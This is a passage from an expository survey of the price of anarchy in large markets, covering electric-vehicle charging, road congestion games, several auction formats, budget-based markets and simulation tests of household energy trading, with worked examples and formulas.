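Prices can also follow different formulas in different hours. Suppose that the price in hour t is affine, $f_t(z) = a_t + b_t z$, where neither number is negative and either can be zero. Let $\hat z$ be the price-taking equilibrium and $\bar z$ the optimum. Price-takers can't do better at the current prices, so

$$J(\hat z) \le \sum_t f_t(\hat z_t)\,\bar z_t = J(\bar z) + \sum_t b_t(\hat z_t - \bar z_t)\,\bar z_t$$

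The product $(\hat z_t - \bar z_t)\bar z_t$ is largest when $\bar z_t$ is half of $\hat z_t$, so it never exceeds $\hat z_t^2/4$. And $b_t\hat z_t^2$ is at most $f_t(\hat z_t)\hat z_t$, the bill for that hour. The last sum is therefore at most a quarter of $J(\hat z)$, which leaves

$$J(\hat z) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,J(\bar z)$$

Roughgarden and Tardos had proved the same upper bound for road networks, and theorists use a similar argument for auctions. Paccagnan and colleagues add the earlier term $c/(\hat J\sqrt N)$ to the bound when there are $N$ owners.

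One of their examples reaches a ratio of exactly 4/3 between what price-takers pay and the lowest possible cost. Each vehicle needs 9 units of electricity. A unit costs 0.15 dollars in each of nine evening hours, whatever the demand, and 0.15z dollars in each of nine morning hours, where z is the average number of units charged per vehicle in that hour. Price-takers move into the morning until it is no longer cheaper, so each charges 1 unit in every morning hour and pays 1.35 dollars. A planner would have each vehicle charge only half a unit in every morning hour and the other 4.5 units in the evening, for 1.0125 dollars.

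Working out the Nash equilibrium for N identical owners gives N/(N + 1) units in each morning hour, and

$$\text{PoA} = \frac43\left(1 - \frac{N}{(N+1)^2}\right)$$

| Owners (N) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 1.223 |
| 100 | 1.320 |
| limit | 1.333 |

The ratio therefore rises with each additional owner. A single owner of the whole fleet pays for every increase in the morning price, and so behaves like the planner. With ten owners, each pays for only a tenth of the increase it causes. Market power reduces the inefficiency here, although it causes the inefficiency in the utility's market.

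Whether the loss is real depends on what the price represents. The social cost in the charging game is the bill, whereas the price of anarchy in the utility's market excludes payments. If the price is the cost of generating the next unit, the total cost of generation is the area under the price curve. Price-takers minimise this total for any increasing price function, because they always move to the hour with the lowest marginal cost. In the last example, generation costs 0.675 dollars per vehicle at the price-taking equilibrium. The plan with the lowest bill saves users a quarter of their bill but raises the generation cost to about 0.844 dollars per vehicle, an increase of 25%.

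### Drivers on a road network

There is no such doubt about road traffic, because the "price" of a road is the time that drivers lose on it. The price-taking equilibrium is also called the Wardrop equilibrium, after John Glen Wardrop's 1952 work on roads. In a congestion game with finitely many drivers, each driver slightly delays the others, while the continuous version treats traffic as a fluid in which a single driver has no effect on delays.

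*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves that every Nash equilibrium of the game with finitely many drivers, including those in which drivers choose routes at random, approaches a price-taking equilibrium as the number of drivers grows, provided that the largest driver's traffic goes to zero and total traffic converges to a finite level. The price of anarchy approaches that of the continuous game, which may exceed one. If the rate at which delays rise with traffic stays between two positive limits and changes smoothly, the distance between the two equilibria is at most a constant times the square root of the largest driver's traffic. The square root arises for the same reason as in the charging game.

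Their main example is a network with two routes. The upper route starts on a road with delay x, where x is its traffic, and continues on a road with a fixed delay of 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. A shortcut with no delay joins the two midpoints, so a driver can take both roads with delay x. Total traffic is 1, and each driver contributes 1/N of it. A road with delay x is then never slower than one with a fixed delay of 1, so everybody taking the shortcut is an equilibrium, with a delay of 2. If half of the drivers took each route instead, everyone's delay would be 1.5. The price of anarchy is

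$$\frac{4N^2}{3N^2+\delta_N}$$

where $\delta_N$ is 1 if N is odd and 0 if it is even. For every even N this is exactly 4/3. The best equilibrium is better in small networks, at 1.14 times the optimal cost with three drivers and 1.27 with ten, but its ratio also rises to 4/3.

Drivers can also become unimportant in another way. Suppose that each driver counts as one full unit of traffic but travels only with probability 1/N, so that the expected traffic is still 1. A driver who takes a road with delay x now finds at least their own car on it, so the delay is at least 1, and the shortcut no longer tempts anyone. The worst equilibrium is the one in which each driver tosses a coin between the two routes. Its expected cost, divided by that of an even split, is

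$$\text{PoA} = \frac{5N-1}{5N-2+\delta_N}$$

where $\delta_N$ is now 1/N for odd N and 0 for even N. This is 1.125 with two drivers, 1.021 with ten and 1.002 with a hundred.

The network, the expected traffic and the number of drivers are the same in both cases, but the ratio stays near 4/3 when drivers shrink and tends to one when they participate at random, because the two sequences approach different continuous games. With random participation, the delay on the variable roads is 1 + x instead of x in the limit, because a participating driver always counts toward the traffic on their own road. Random participation does not always lower the ratio. With a road of delay x beside a road with a fixed delay of 2, the ratio tends to 1 if drivers shrink and to 8/7 if they participate at random.

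Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, find the worst-case price of anarchy when drivers travel at random and all delays are affine. If each driver travels with probability at most 1/4, the ratio is at most 4/3. Above 1/4, the bound rises with the probability and reaches 5/2, the value for ordinary congestion games, when everyone is certain to travel. If the number of drivers has an upper limit, the ratio tends to one as the probability goes to zero, because a driver is then nearly always alone on the road. Without that limit, there can be enough drivers to keep the roads busy, and 4/3 remains the best guarantee.

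### When traffic grows and the roads stay the same

In all these examples, total traffic, or demand per unit of capacity, stays fixed while it is divided among more participants. Much traffic research considers a different limit, in which more and more traffic enters the same roads. In a market, this corresponds to more buyers competing for the same capacity.

Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021), in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, have an example that separates the two limits. One road has delay x and the other x + 1. If total traffic is 1, everybody takes the first road, while the optimum would send a quarter of them down the second. The price of anarchy is 8/7 with four drivers, and also with four million. But suppose that total traffic is T, at least 1, and that individual drivers are negligible. The ratio is then

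$$1 + \frac{1}{4T^2+4T-1}$$

which is 8/7 for T = 1 and 1.002 for T = 10. The fixed delay of 1 matters less and less as traffic builds up, so both delays come to resemble the same pure power, for which price-takers are efficient.

The ratio falls only because the optimal total grows, so the drivers are no better off. Their average delay rises from 1 at T = 1 to 5.5 at T = 10, and the total time wasted is exactly 1/8 for every T.

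The price of anarchy follows the same pattern in the network that reaches the 4/3 ceiling, which has one road whose delay equals its traffic x and another with a fixed delay of 1. When total traffic T is at most 1/2, the price of anarchy is one, because everyone takes the first road, which is optimal. It then climbs to its peak of 4/3 at T = 1, a medium level of traffic, and falls as T/(T − 1/4), to 1.026 at T = 10.

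Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (*When is selfish routing bad?*, 2017) found a similar pattern in a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls. The ratio is exactly one below about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above one, and then falls back. At the city's median of roughly 360,000 trips an hour, it is about 1.005. Delays in this model typically rise with the fourth power of traffic. Cominetti and colleagues quote a formula of Roughgarden's that allows ratios of up to 2.15 for such delays.

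Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy tends to one in both light and heavy traffic for every network with polynomial delays. Their proof for several origins and destinations assumes that each pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. *Selfishness need not be bad* (Wu, 2018) drops this assumption for heavy traffic. These results are consistent with the ceiling of 4/3 for affine delays. The worst ratio across all networks with affine delays is 4/3 at every level of traffic, because for each level some network reaches it. In any one of those networks, the ratio still falls to one as traffic grows.

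Those theorems concern drivers who are negligible. For drivers of any size, Wu and colleagues prove that if all delays are polynomials of the same degree, and the drivers' chosen routes form a Nash equilibrium, then

$$\text{PoA} \le 1 + O\!\left(\frac1T\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}\right)$$

where d is the traffic of the largest driver and O(·) hides constants that depend on the network. The 1/T term is the inefficiency of price-takers, and the square root is the distance between drivers of finite size and price-takers. If drivers choose routes at random, the proof gives a slower rate, with a sixth root in place of the square root.

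Both terms have to vanish. In the example with delays x and x + 1 and a total traffic of 1, each driver's share of the traffic shrinks but the first term does not. Now suppose the delays are x and 2x and there are two drivers with n units of traffic each. These delays are pure powers, so price-takers would be efficient. But both drivers taking the first road is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched to the second would still face a delay of 2n. The total cost is 4n², compared with 3n² if they took different roads, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 however large n is.

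When delays are polynomials of different degrees, the price of anarchy may not tend to one even if d/T tends to zero. In an example by Wu and colleagues, two large drivers use a pair of steep roads, while a crowd elsewhere makes up almost all of the traffic. The two drivers' share of the traffic goes to zero, but they cause almost all of the cost, and the price of anarchy tends to 16/9. If there is an upper limit on the size of every driver, it tends to one for polynomials of any degrees. The proven rate can be slow, though. With fourth-power delays it is $T^{-1/8}$, and this is proven only when every origin-destination pair keeps a minimum share of the traffic.

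### A network that never becomes efficient

Polynomials behave well because, at high traffic, doubling the traffic multiplies the delay by a nearly constant factor. Functions for which this holds for every multiple, not only for doubling, are called regularly varying, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove convergence for them in general, if the delays on different roads are also comparable with one another. Without regular variation, price-takers can remain inefficient at every level of traffic. Their example has three parallel roads, with delays

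$$x^d\left[1+\tfrac12\sin(\log x)\right], \qquad x^d, \qquad x^d\left[1+\tfrac12\cos(\log x)\right]$$

where d is now a whole number. From d = 2 upward all three are smooth and convex, and none looks unusual on a graph.

Price-takers divide themselves so that the three delays are equal. That division is optimal only if $xf'(x)/f(x)$ is also equal on all three roads. This ratio is always d on the middle road, so it must be d on the other two as well. That happens on the first road only where cos(log x) is zero, and on the third only where sin(log x) is zero, so the logarithms of the traffic on those two roads must differ by at least π/2, or about 1.57. But at such points the brackets equal 1/2 or 3/2, so equal delays allow the logarithms to differ by at most (log 3)/d, which is at most 1.1. The price-takers' division is therefore never optimal.

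Multiplying all the traffic by $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535, returns the sines and cosines to the same values and multiplies every delay by the same factor. As traffic grows, the price of anarchy therefore keeps cycling between two values above one. The loss can be small, for example about 0.3% with d = 2 and a total traffic of 2.82 units.

Less regular delays can raise the price of anarchy much more. In *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini (2016) describe two roads, one with delay x and the other with a delay that jumps in steps, each step *a* times as high as the one before. As traffic grows, the price of anarchy keeps moving between one and (4 + 4*a*)/(4 + 3*a*), which is 1.2 for *a* = 2 and approaches 4/3 for large *a*. They also prove that in some networks the peaks grow without limit.

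## Do auctions and exchange markets behave the same way?

In the utility's market, participants can change their quantities by any amount, and the equilibrium is the only solution of a minimisation problem. In most auctions, goods come in whole units, so a bid either wins a unit or doesn't. Participants know their own values but not one another's, so a strategy is a rule that sets a bid for every value a participant might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of these rules, one for each participant, where nobody can gain on average by changing only their own. An auction can have many of these equilibria, and they are usually too hard to calculate. The price of anarchy for an auction is the best possible expected welfare divided by expected welfare at the worst equilibrium, so a ratio of one again means no loss.

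### One bid can set the price in a market of any size

A uniform-price auction gives the units to the highest bids, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) uses an example by the economist Jeroen Swinkels in which some welfare is lost however large the auction gets. There are N bidders and N units, and each bidder wants up to two. Each bidder's two values are drawn at random between 2 and 3 dollars, and the higher one is the value of the first unit.

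In one equilibrium, every bidder bids their true value for a first unit and zero for a second. The N positive bids win the N units, the highest losing bid is zero, and nobody pays anything. A bidder who wants a second unit has to outbid somebody else's first bid, which is at least 2 dollars and then sets the price. The bidder would pay at least 4 dollars for two units instead of nothing for one, and the second unit is worth at most 3 dollars. So each bidder takes one unit, worth 2.67 dollars on average. The best allocation gives some bidders two units and others none, and its average value per unit approaches 2.75 dollars as N grows. The price of anarchy is therefore at least about 1.03 in a large market, because one extra bid can raise the price by 2 dollars however large N is.

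Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, describe a worse case, which they call a bullying equilibrium. Suppose there are N bidders and N/2 units. Half of the bidders value a unit at 10 dollars and the other half at 1 dollar. The low-value bidders all bid 10 dollars and the high-value bidders all bid zero, so the low-value bidders win every unit and pay nothing. A high-value bidder who outbid one of them would pay 10 dollars and gain nothing. Welfare is a tenth of the best possible, and it would be a thousandth if the low value were one cent.

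This equilibrium depends on the number of units exactly matching the number of low-value bidders. With one unit fewer, the low-value bidders would compete with each other, the price would be 10 dollars, and each winner would lose 9. Bidding 10 dollars would therefore lose money on average if the chance of a small shortage were more than about one in ten. Theorems about large auctions usually assume some randomness in the number of units or bidders.

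### How fast double auctions become efficient

Economists had convergence rates for the double auction before the term "price of anarchy" existed. In a double auction, N/2 sellers with one item each submit asks, N/2 buyers who each want one item submit bids, and all trades happen at a single price that balances supply and demand. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves that in any equilibrium traders misstate their values by at most a constant divided by N, and that the inefficiency is at most a constant divided by N².

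A rough calculation shows where these rates come from. A buyer's bid affects the price only if it happens to be the bid that sets it. Suppose that this is so, and that the buyer lowers its bid by a small amount d. It saves d dollars, unless another trader's bid or ask lies in the gap, in which case it loses a purchase that would have gained it v − b, its value minus its bid. If there are cN bids and asks per dollar near the price, the chance of this is about cNd. The buyer has no reason to go lower once

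$$d = cNd\,(v - b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v - b = \frac{1}{cN}$$

Buyers bid below their values, and sellers raise their asks by a similar amount. The only trades that fail to happen are those whose gain is of the order 1/N, where N is the number of participants. The number of such trades stays roughly constant as N grows, while the total gain from trade grows in proportion to N, so the share of the gain that traders lose falls as 1/N².

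Other trading rules converge more slowly than the double auction. Rustichini's working-paper version of the article gives a rate of only 1/N for a rule under which buyers and sellers can face different prices, and 1/√N for a price fixed in advance. At a fixed price, the numbers of willing buyers and willing sellers typically differ by about √N, so some traders who would have gained a lot find no partner. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) rank trading rules by how they perform in the least favourable market of each size, and prove that no plausible rule has a faster rate than the double auction.

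The 1994 result requires independent values and one item per trader. In *Efficiency of large double auctions*, Cripps and Swinkels (2006) allow traders to trade several units and to have values that are neither symmetric nor independent, as long as there is "a little independence" between them. In every equilibrium with trade, inefficiency still disappears at the rate 1/N^(2−a), for any positive a.

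Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, studies auctions with bidders on only one side, in a model that allows for uncertainty about supply and demand. He proves that uniform-price auctions and auctions in which winners pay their own bids become arbitrarily close to efficient as they grow. Baisa and Burkett, in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*, point out that this result requires every bidder's demand to be a negligible part of the total. That rules out a bidder like the large user of the communication link, who kept half the capacity however many small users joined.

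### A bound that does not require the equilibrium

In *Asymptotic Efficiency for Discriminatory Private Value Auctions* (1999), Swinkels had already avoided calculating equilibria. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness method, which Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted to auctions, does this in a general way. Write $u_n(s)$ for participant n's value minus its payment when the bids are s, $s_{-n}$ for everyone else's bids, R(s) for the seller's revenue and OPT for the best possible welfare. An auction is (θ, μ)-smooth if each participant has an alternative bid $s_n^*$, which does not depend on the current bids, such that for every s

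$$\sum_n u_n(s_n^*, s_{-n}) \;\ge\; \theta\,\text{OPT} - \mu R(s)$$

The left-hand side adds up what each participant would get by switching to its alternative bid while the others kept theirs. This total is at least θ times the best possible welfare, minus μ times what the bidders now pay.

At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the sum of the participants' actual utilities is at least as large as the right-hand side. Welfare W is that sum plus the revenue, which gives

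$$W \ge \theta\,\text{OPT} + (1-\mu)R$$

If μ is at most 1, the last term is nonnegative, so W ≥ θ OPT. If μ is greater than 1, then μW ≥ θ OPT, because revenue cannot exceed welfare at an equilibrium. Either way, the price of anarchy is at most max{1, μ}/θ. The proof never uses the equilibrium bids, and a version of it covers private values.

Feldman and colleagues extend the definition to a sequence of increasingly large auctions. The sequence is smooth in the large if, for every positive ε, the inequality holds with θ(1 − ε) in place of θ once N is large enough. The limit of the price of anarchy is then at most max{1, μ}/θ.

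The check for this condition replaces each participant's utility with an approximate one, the utility the participant would get if its own bids had no effect on prices. The approximate utility must satisfy the original inequality, and its difference from the true utility must shrink to zero as N grows. OPT must also be at least ρN for some positive ρ, so that an error of ε per participant, or εN in total, is at most a fraction ε/ρ of the optimum.

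In a uniform-price auction, a participant who ignores its effect on prices believes it can buy its part of the optimal allocation at current prices. Its gain would be the value of that bundle minus the bundle's price. Summed over all participants, these gains are at least OPT minus the revenue, so θ and μ are both 1 and the limit of the price of anarchy is one.

The argument also has to cover bidders who need several goods together and might win only some of them. In the alternative bid, the participant offers the value of the whole bundle for each unit in it. If the participant still misses a unit, that unit's price is at least the value of the bundle. The bundle's value minus its full price is then zero or negative, and the participant's payoff is at least that amount, even after paying for the units it won.

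### Bidders who may not turn up

The main theorem of Feldman and colleagues concerns a seller who runs simultaneous uniform-price auctions, one for each of m goods. The number of goods stays fixed, and the number of units of each grows in proportion to N, the number of participants. Each participant wants at most r units of any good, and participants' values are independent. Values and bids have an upper limit that does not depend on N, and any non-empty bundle is worth at least some positive minimum. Each participant independently fails to turn up with a fixed probability δ. Under these conditions, the price of anarchy tends to one as N grows, and the lost share of welfare is at most a constant divided by √N.

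In small markets of this kind, the price of anarchy can be of the order √m, where m is the number of goods. With a hundred goods, bidders can lose most of the possible welfare. This loss disappears as the market grows large, even though participants have to bid on each good separately. Someone who needs both a flight and a hotel room, for example, cannot bid on the pair.

Random absence matters because it hides from each participant whether its bid is the one that sets the price. A participant wins a different number of units under the true and approximate utilities only if the number of competing bids above one of its own is one of a few exact values, close to the number of units. When absence is random, no exact value is likely. For participants who want one unit of each good, the probability of exactly q competing bids is at most

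$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{q\,\delta(1-\delta)}}$$

With δ = 10%, this is 6.7% for 10,000 bids and 0.67% for a million. The price a participant pays also differs slightly between the two utilities, but the same limit on probabilities makes the expected difference shrink to zero.

The alternative bid also has to account for randomness, because a participant's optimal bundle depends on who turns up. In the proof, the participant draws a hypothetical list of arrivals at random and bids for the bundle that would be optimal with that list. The real list comes from the same distribution, so the expected values are the same as if the participant had known it.

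The guarantee applies only to very large markets. Suppose there is one good, nobody wants more than one unit, no value or bid exceeds $2, and optimal welfare averages $1 per participant. With δ = 10%, the proof guarantees 95% efficiency only when there are at least about 2.6 million units. This bound is probably very loose, like the published bounds for the utility's market.

### Why random supply may not be enough

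With a single good, a random number of units can replace the random absence of bidders, as in the work of Swinkels. With several goods in separate auctions it may not, as Feldman and colleagues show in an example with 3,000 bidders. A thousand want a unit of good A and a thousand want a unit of good B, and each values that unit at 50 cents. The other thousand want one unit of either good and value it at 1 dollar. The number of units of each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and nobody knows it when bidding.

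In one equilibrium, half the flexible bidders bid 1 dollar for A, the other half bid 1 dollar for B, and everyone else bids 50 cents. A flexible bidder who chose A gets a unit for 50 cents if there are more than 500 units of A. If there are fewer, the highest losing bid is 1 dollar, so even the winners gain nothing. A flexible bidder gains 25 cents on average.

Bidding on both goods doesn't help. A flexible bidder who does this gains 50 cents when exactly one good is plentiful, which happens half the time. When both are plentiful, the bidder buys two units for 50 cents each but can use only one, and so gains nothing. The average gain is again 25 cents at best.

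Suppose the supply turns out to be 200 units of A and 800 of B. The 200 units of A go to flexible bidders, and the other 300 who chose A get nothing. In the auction for B, all 500 flexible bidders win, and the remaining 300 units go to people who value them at 50 cents. Welfare is 200 + 500 + 150 = 850 dollars. Giving all 1,000 units to the 1,000 flexible bidders would have produced welfare of 1,000 dollars.

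Averaged over all supplies, with t bidders in each group, the best possible welfare is 11t/12 and equilibrium welfare is 7t/8. Their ratio tends to 22/21, or about 1.048, as the market grows. With many goods instead of two, and total supply about equal to the number of flexible bidders, the ratio approaches 8/7. Each bidder is negligible but still has to guess which good will be plentiful, which Feldman and colleagues call a search friction.

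The guess leads to a large loss because supply swings so widely. If the number of units of each good stayed within about √t of t/2, the same bids would send only about √t bidders to the wrong auction, and the loss would become a vanishing share of the total as t grows. Random absence causes swings of this smaller size, which make it uncertain whose bid sets the price but are too small to change which goods are scarce.

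### When the auctioneer prices all goods together

In a Walrasian auction, participants state their values for whole bundles of goods. The auctioneer then finds prices at which supply meets demand and everyone gets a bundle they like best at those prices, according to their stated values. A bidder who would accept either of two goods can say so, and the auctioneer can supply whichever is plentiful. Cole and Tao prove that in such auctions random supply is enough for the price of anarchy to tend to one.

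Their main condition on preferences is gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one good never lowers the demand for another. Left and right shoes violate it, since raising the price of one lowers the demand for the other. Without this condition, prices that satisfy everyone may not exist. They also assume that each participant wants at most k items and that the expected value of any single item is at most ζ. They measure the size of the market by a number L, defined so that the probability of any exact number of copies of a good is at most 1/L, whatever the numbers of the other goods.

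The proof bounds the probability that one participant can change the price much. With a single good, the price can only fall as the number of copies rises, from at most U dollars down to zero. It can therefore drop by more than ε dollars at no more than U/ε different numbers of copies. Each of those numbers occurs with probability at most 1/L, so the probability that any of them occurs is at most U/(εL). At all other numbers, adding or removing one copy hardly changes the price.

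For one good, with ρ the optimal welfare per participant, their bound on the lost share of welfare is

$$\frac{3k(k+1)\zeta}{\rho}\,Y\left\lceil \log_2\frac{1}{Y}\right\rceil, \qquad Y = \frac{2(k+2)}{L}$$

If k = 1 and ζ is twice ρ, the bound guarantees 95% efficiency once L reaches about 17,000. The number of participants needed depends on how uncertain the supply is. If every number of copies between 0 and 17,000 is equally likely, L is large enough. If the number of copies is the number of heads in N coin tosses, L grows only as √N, and the guarantee requires about 190 million participants. In the coin-toss case, the efficiency loss is at most a constant times log N/√N.

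Some such condition is necessary, because if everyone knows the exact number of copies, the bullying equilibrium persists however large the market is. The theorem rules out this equilibrium without assuming a limit on overbidding, whereas earlier work on small markets had to assume one.

### Buyers with money to spend

Cole and Tao also study Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets to spend on divisible goods and no other use for the money, like a department that must spend its allocation by the end of the year. Buyers report their preferences, and the market computes the prices at which everything sells. A buyer can gain by misreporting.

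Here L is the total of all budgets divided by the largest one. With m goods, the price of anarchy is at most

$$e^{m/L}$$

For five goods and equal budgets, this bound is 1.65 with ten buyers, 1.05 with a hundred and 1.005 with a thousand. The theorem again assumes gross substitutes, and also that doubling a buyer's bundle doubles the buyer's utility. It doesn't require uncertainty, because goods are divisible and there is no last unit whose price can jump. A buyer who switches from a false report to the truth raises no price by more than the largest budget, which is a small fraction of all the money when L is large.

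The result does not extend to buyers who need goods in fixed proportions. In some markets with such buyers, the ratio is at least m even when L is large.

The ratio in this theorem compares the Nash equilibrium with the outcome when all buyers report truthfully, not with the highest possible total utility. It corresponds to the first of the two factors in the charging game, which separated the effect of strategic behaviour from the inefficiency of price-takers. Cole and Tao argue that the highest possible total is too demanding a standard, since there may be no prices that lead to it. Against that standard, the ratio in some markets with N buyers grows at least as fast as √N.

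### Auctions that stay inefficient

Smoothness also gives limits above one. Feldman and colleagues use it to rederive the upper bound of 4/3 for congestion games with affine delays, and to study greedy auctions, in which each participant bids for a bundle of at most d goods and the auctioneer accepts the highest bids first while the goods last. The price of anarchy in these auctions is at most d + 1 in a small market and, if the supply is uncertain enough, at most d in a large one. Feldman and colleagues show that it can stay at d in large markets.

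For d = 2, suppose four goods are in equal supply. Some bidders offer 1 dollar for goods 1 and 2 together, others offer 1 dollar for goods 3 and 4, and a third group offers 1.01 dollars for goods 1 and 3. The auctioneer serves the third group first, which uses up goods 1 and 3 and leaves goods 2 and 4 useless to everyone. Each pair sold this way brings 1.01 dollars of welfare and blocks two bids worth 2 dollars in total. This happens even when everyone bids truthfully, so a larger market cannot remove the loss.

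When bidders want bundles, separate auctions and greedy auctions have similar worst cases in small markets, both roughly proportional to d. They differ only in the large-market limit, where separate auctions do better.

### A guarantee of one half

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, consider a platform that divides a fixed budget B among contributors, such as people who make videos. Each contributor decides whether to take part and has a private cost of doing so. The platform sees who takes part but not what it costs them. The value of a set of contributors, v(S), has diminishing returns, so a newcomer adds less to a larger set. The payment rule gives contributor n a share of the budget equal to the share of the value that would disappear without them:

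$$p_n = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{n\})}{v(S)}$$

The market counts as large when q, the largest individual cost divided by the budget, is small. The price of anarchy is the highest value the platform could get if it knew all costs and paid exactly those, divided by the value it gets at the worst equilibrium. This ratio measures value to the platform, not total welfare.

The proof takes one step per absent contributor. If contributor n has a cost of $c_n$ and stays out of an equilibrium set S, the payment for joining can't exceed that cost, which rearranges to

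$$v(S \cup \{n\}) - v(S) \le \frac{c_n/B}{1 - c_n/B}\,v(S)$$

The costs of the contributors in the optimal set add up to at most B. Because of diminishing returns, the missing value is at most the sum of what each absent contributor would add alone, which is at most v(S)/(1 − q). Hence

$$\text{PoA} \le 1 + \frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{2-q}{1-q}$$

As q goes to zero, the bound falls to 2, so the platform is sure of about half of the best possible value.

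This guarantee is tight. Suppose the budget is 100 dollars, one contributor has no cost and is worth 90, and ten others cost 10 dollars each and are worth 10 each. If only the first takes part, that contributor receives the whole budget. Any one of the others would raise the value from 90 to 100 by joining and would receive a tenth of the budget, or 10 dollars. That only covers the cost, so none of them gains by joining and the value stays at 90. The costs total 100 dollars, so the platform could have afforded everyone, for a value of 190. The ratio is 2.11, the bound for q = 0.1. With smaller contributors in the same proportions, the ratio falls toward 2 but never below it.

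A different payment rule would not help if it is deterministic, ignores costs and always leaves the game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Suppose there are 21 equally valuable contributors, each with a cost of 10 dollars, and a budget of 100 dollars. At most ten can take part in an equilibrium, and any outsider who joined would receive at most 10 dollars. Now suppose instead that those taking part have costs of zero, and that ten of the outsiders have costs exactly equal to what they would receive for joining. The payments stay the same because the rule ignores costs, so the same set is still an equilibrium. But the budget would now cover both groups, which together provide at least twice the value.

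## What have tests on randomly drawn markets found?

Theorems about the price of anarchy describe the worst market in a class, or the limit as the number of participants N grows. To find out how much efficiency an ordinary market of moderate size loses, researchers randomly draw many sets of costs, capacities and needs at each market size and calculate the price of anarchy for each one. Each set is called a scenario, and the procedure is called a scenario test.

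### How a scenario test works

The researcher fixes the number of participants, N, and draws each participant's costs and limits from stated ranges. They then compute the equilibrium and the social optimum, and divide the equilibrium's cost by the optimum's. They repeat this with new draws, then do the same for other values of N.

The computation is easy in the energy markets because the equilibrium minimises the true costs plus a penalty, so each scenario takes two ordinary minimisation problems. Another method is to work out each participant's best bid in turn until nobody wants to change. *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding* compares the two methods for markets of 2 to 32 households. The computing time of the turn-by-turn method rises sharply with the number of households, while the single minimisation takes about the same time throughout.

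In one example, with numbers from the ranges that Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues use for the utility's market, two participants must provide 100 kWh. Their marginal costs rise by 0.004 dollars with each kWh, starting at 0.37 dollars for participant 1 and 0.43 for participant 2. At the optimum they provide 57.5 and 42.5 kWh, for 49.78 dollars. With a price impact of 0.0042 dollars per kWh, which follows from the operator's rule with δ = 0.6, they provide 53.7 and 46.3 kWh at equilibrium. This costs 6 cents more than the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.001. The markup is about a quarter of the price.

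The tests differ in the number of draws, whether they report the mean or the worst draw, and what they hold fixed as N grows.

| Test | Draws per size | What it reports | What stays the same as N grows | Ratio in large markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding* | 10 | Every draw | Range of needs per household | Tends to one |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | 5 | Every draw | Range of needs per household, α | Tends to one from below |
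| Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues | 10 | Mean | Total requirement, α(N − 1) | Close to one |
| Paccagnan and colleagues, cubic price | 100 | Worst draw | Range of needs per vehicle | Tends to one |
| Paccagnan and colleagues, mixed prices | 100 | Worst draw | Range of needs per vehicle | Close to 1.33 |

### Households that trade electricity

In the 2019 test of household trading, N runs from 2 to 100. Each household has to cut its load by between 0 and 1,000 kilowatts. Its cost is $c_n x_n^2 + d_n x_n$, with $c_n$ between 0.001 and 0.01 and $d_n$ between 0.02 and 0.12. The equilibrium costs more than the optimum in all ten scenarios. The excess is largest with two households, at under 5%, and is under 0.15% beyond 60 households. The households' marginal costs also get closer to each other as N rises, as happens when trade approaches the efficient amount. Because 5% and 0.15% are upper limits,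 we can't tell from them whether the excess falls as 1/N, as in the paper's own bound, or as 1/N², as the sharper argument gives.

The convergence theorem in that paper assumes that every household has the same price sensitivity. Another set of runs instead draws each household's sensitivity at random between 0 and 200A, where A ranges from 1 to 10. These runs measure the average cost gap per household rather than the ratio. The gap goes to zero for every A, at slightly different speeds.

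This is easy to explain. If household n withholds a unit, the price rises by

$$\gamma_n = \frac{1}{\sum_{m \ne n} \alpha_m}$$

The sum grows with every newcomer who responds to the price at all, so each household's price impact shrinks much as it does when sensitivities are equal. The paper treats A as the degree of heterogeneity, but raising A from 1 to 10 is the same as multiplying every sensitivity by ten, which cuts the price impact to a tenth and leaves the relative differences between households unchanged. The runs therefore cover one pattern of unequal sensitivities at several price impacts. They don't include, for instance, a market in which one household supplies nearly all of the response.

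Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran the 2020 test on households that choose both production and consumption. They varied the number of households, N, from 2 to 50 and kept α at 100. For each household, they randomly drew a production capacity between 20 and 40 kWh, a minimum consumption between 5 and 10 kWh, and a maximum consumption between 15 and 30 kWh. The value of a household's first kWh was between 0 and 1 dollar. In all five runs, the ratio approached one from below because the net costs were negative.

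The theorem assumes that each household on its own has a negative net cost, but with the stated ranges, about 22% of the households drawn have a positive one. An example is a household that must consume at least 7.5 kWh but values the first kWh at only 10 cents. In a large market, the other households outweigh these. In a market of two, both households are of this kind in about one draw in twenty, and a ratio of two positive costs is then at least one instead of at most one.

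The value of α is also below the level that guarantees the bidding algorithm will converge. For these ranges, that level can be as high as 196 with 50 households. In separate runs with 50 households, the algorithm still converged in about eight rounds when α was 50, 75, 100 or 125, and failed only at 25.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also varied how different the households are while keeping N at 100. They started with identical households and gradually added types, drawing 50 scenarios at each step. As the number of types grew, the average saving from trade, compared with every household supplying itself, rose and varied less from draw to draw. Identical households have no reason to trade, so their price of anarchy is one even though the market saves them nothing.

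### A utility that needs 100 kWh

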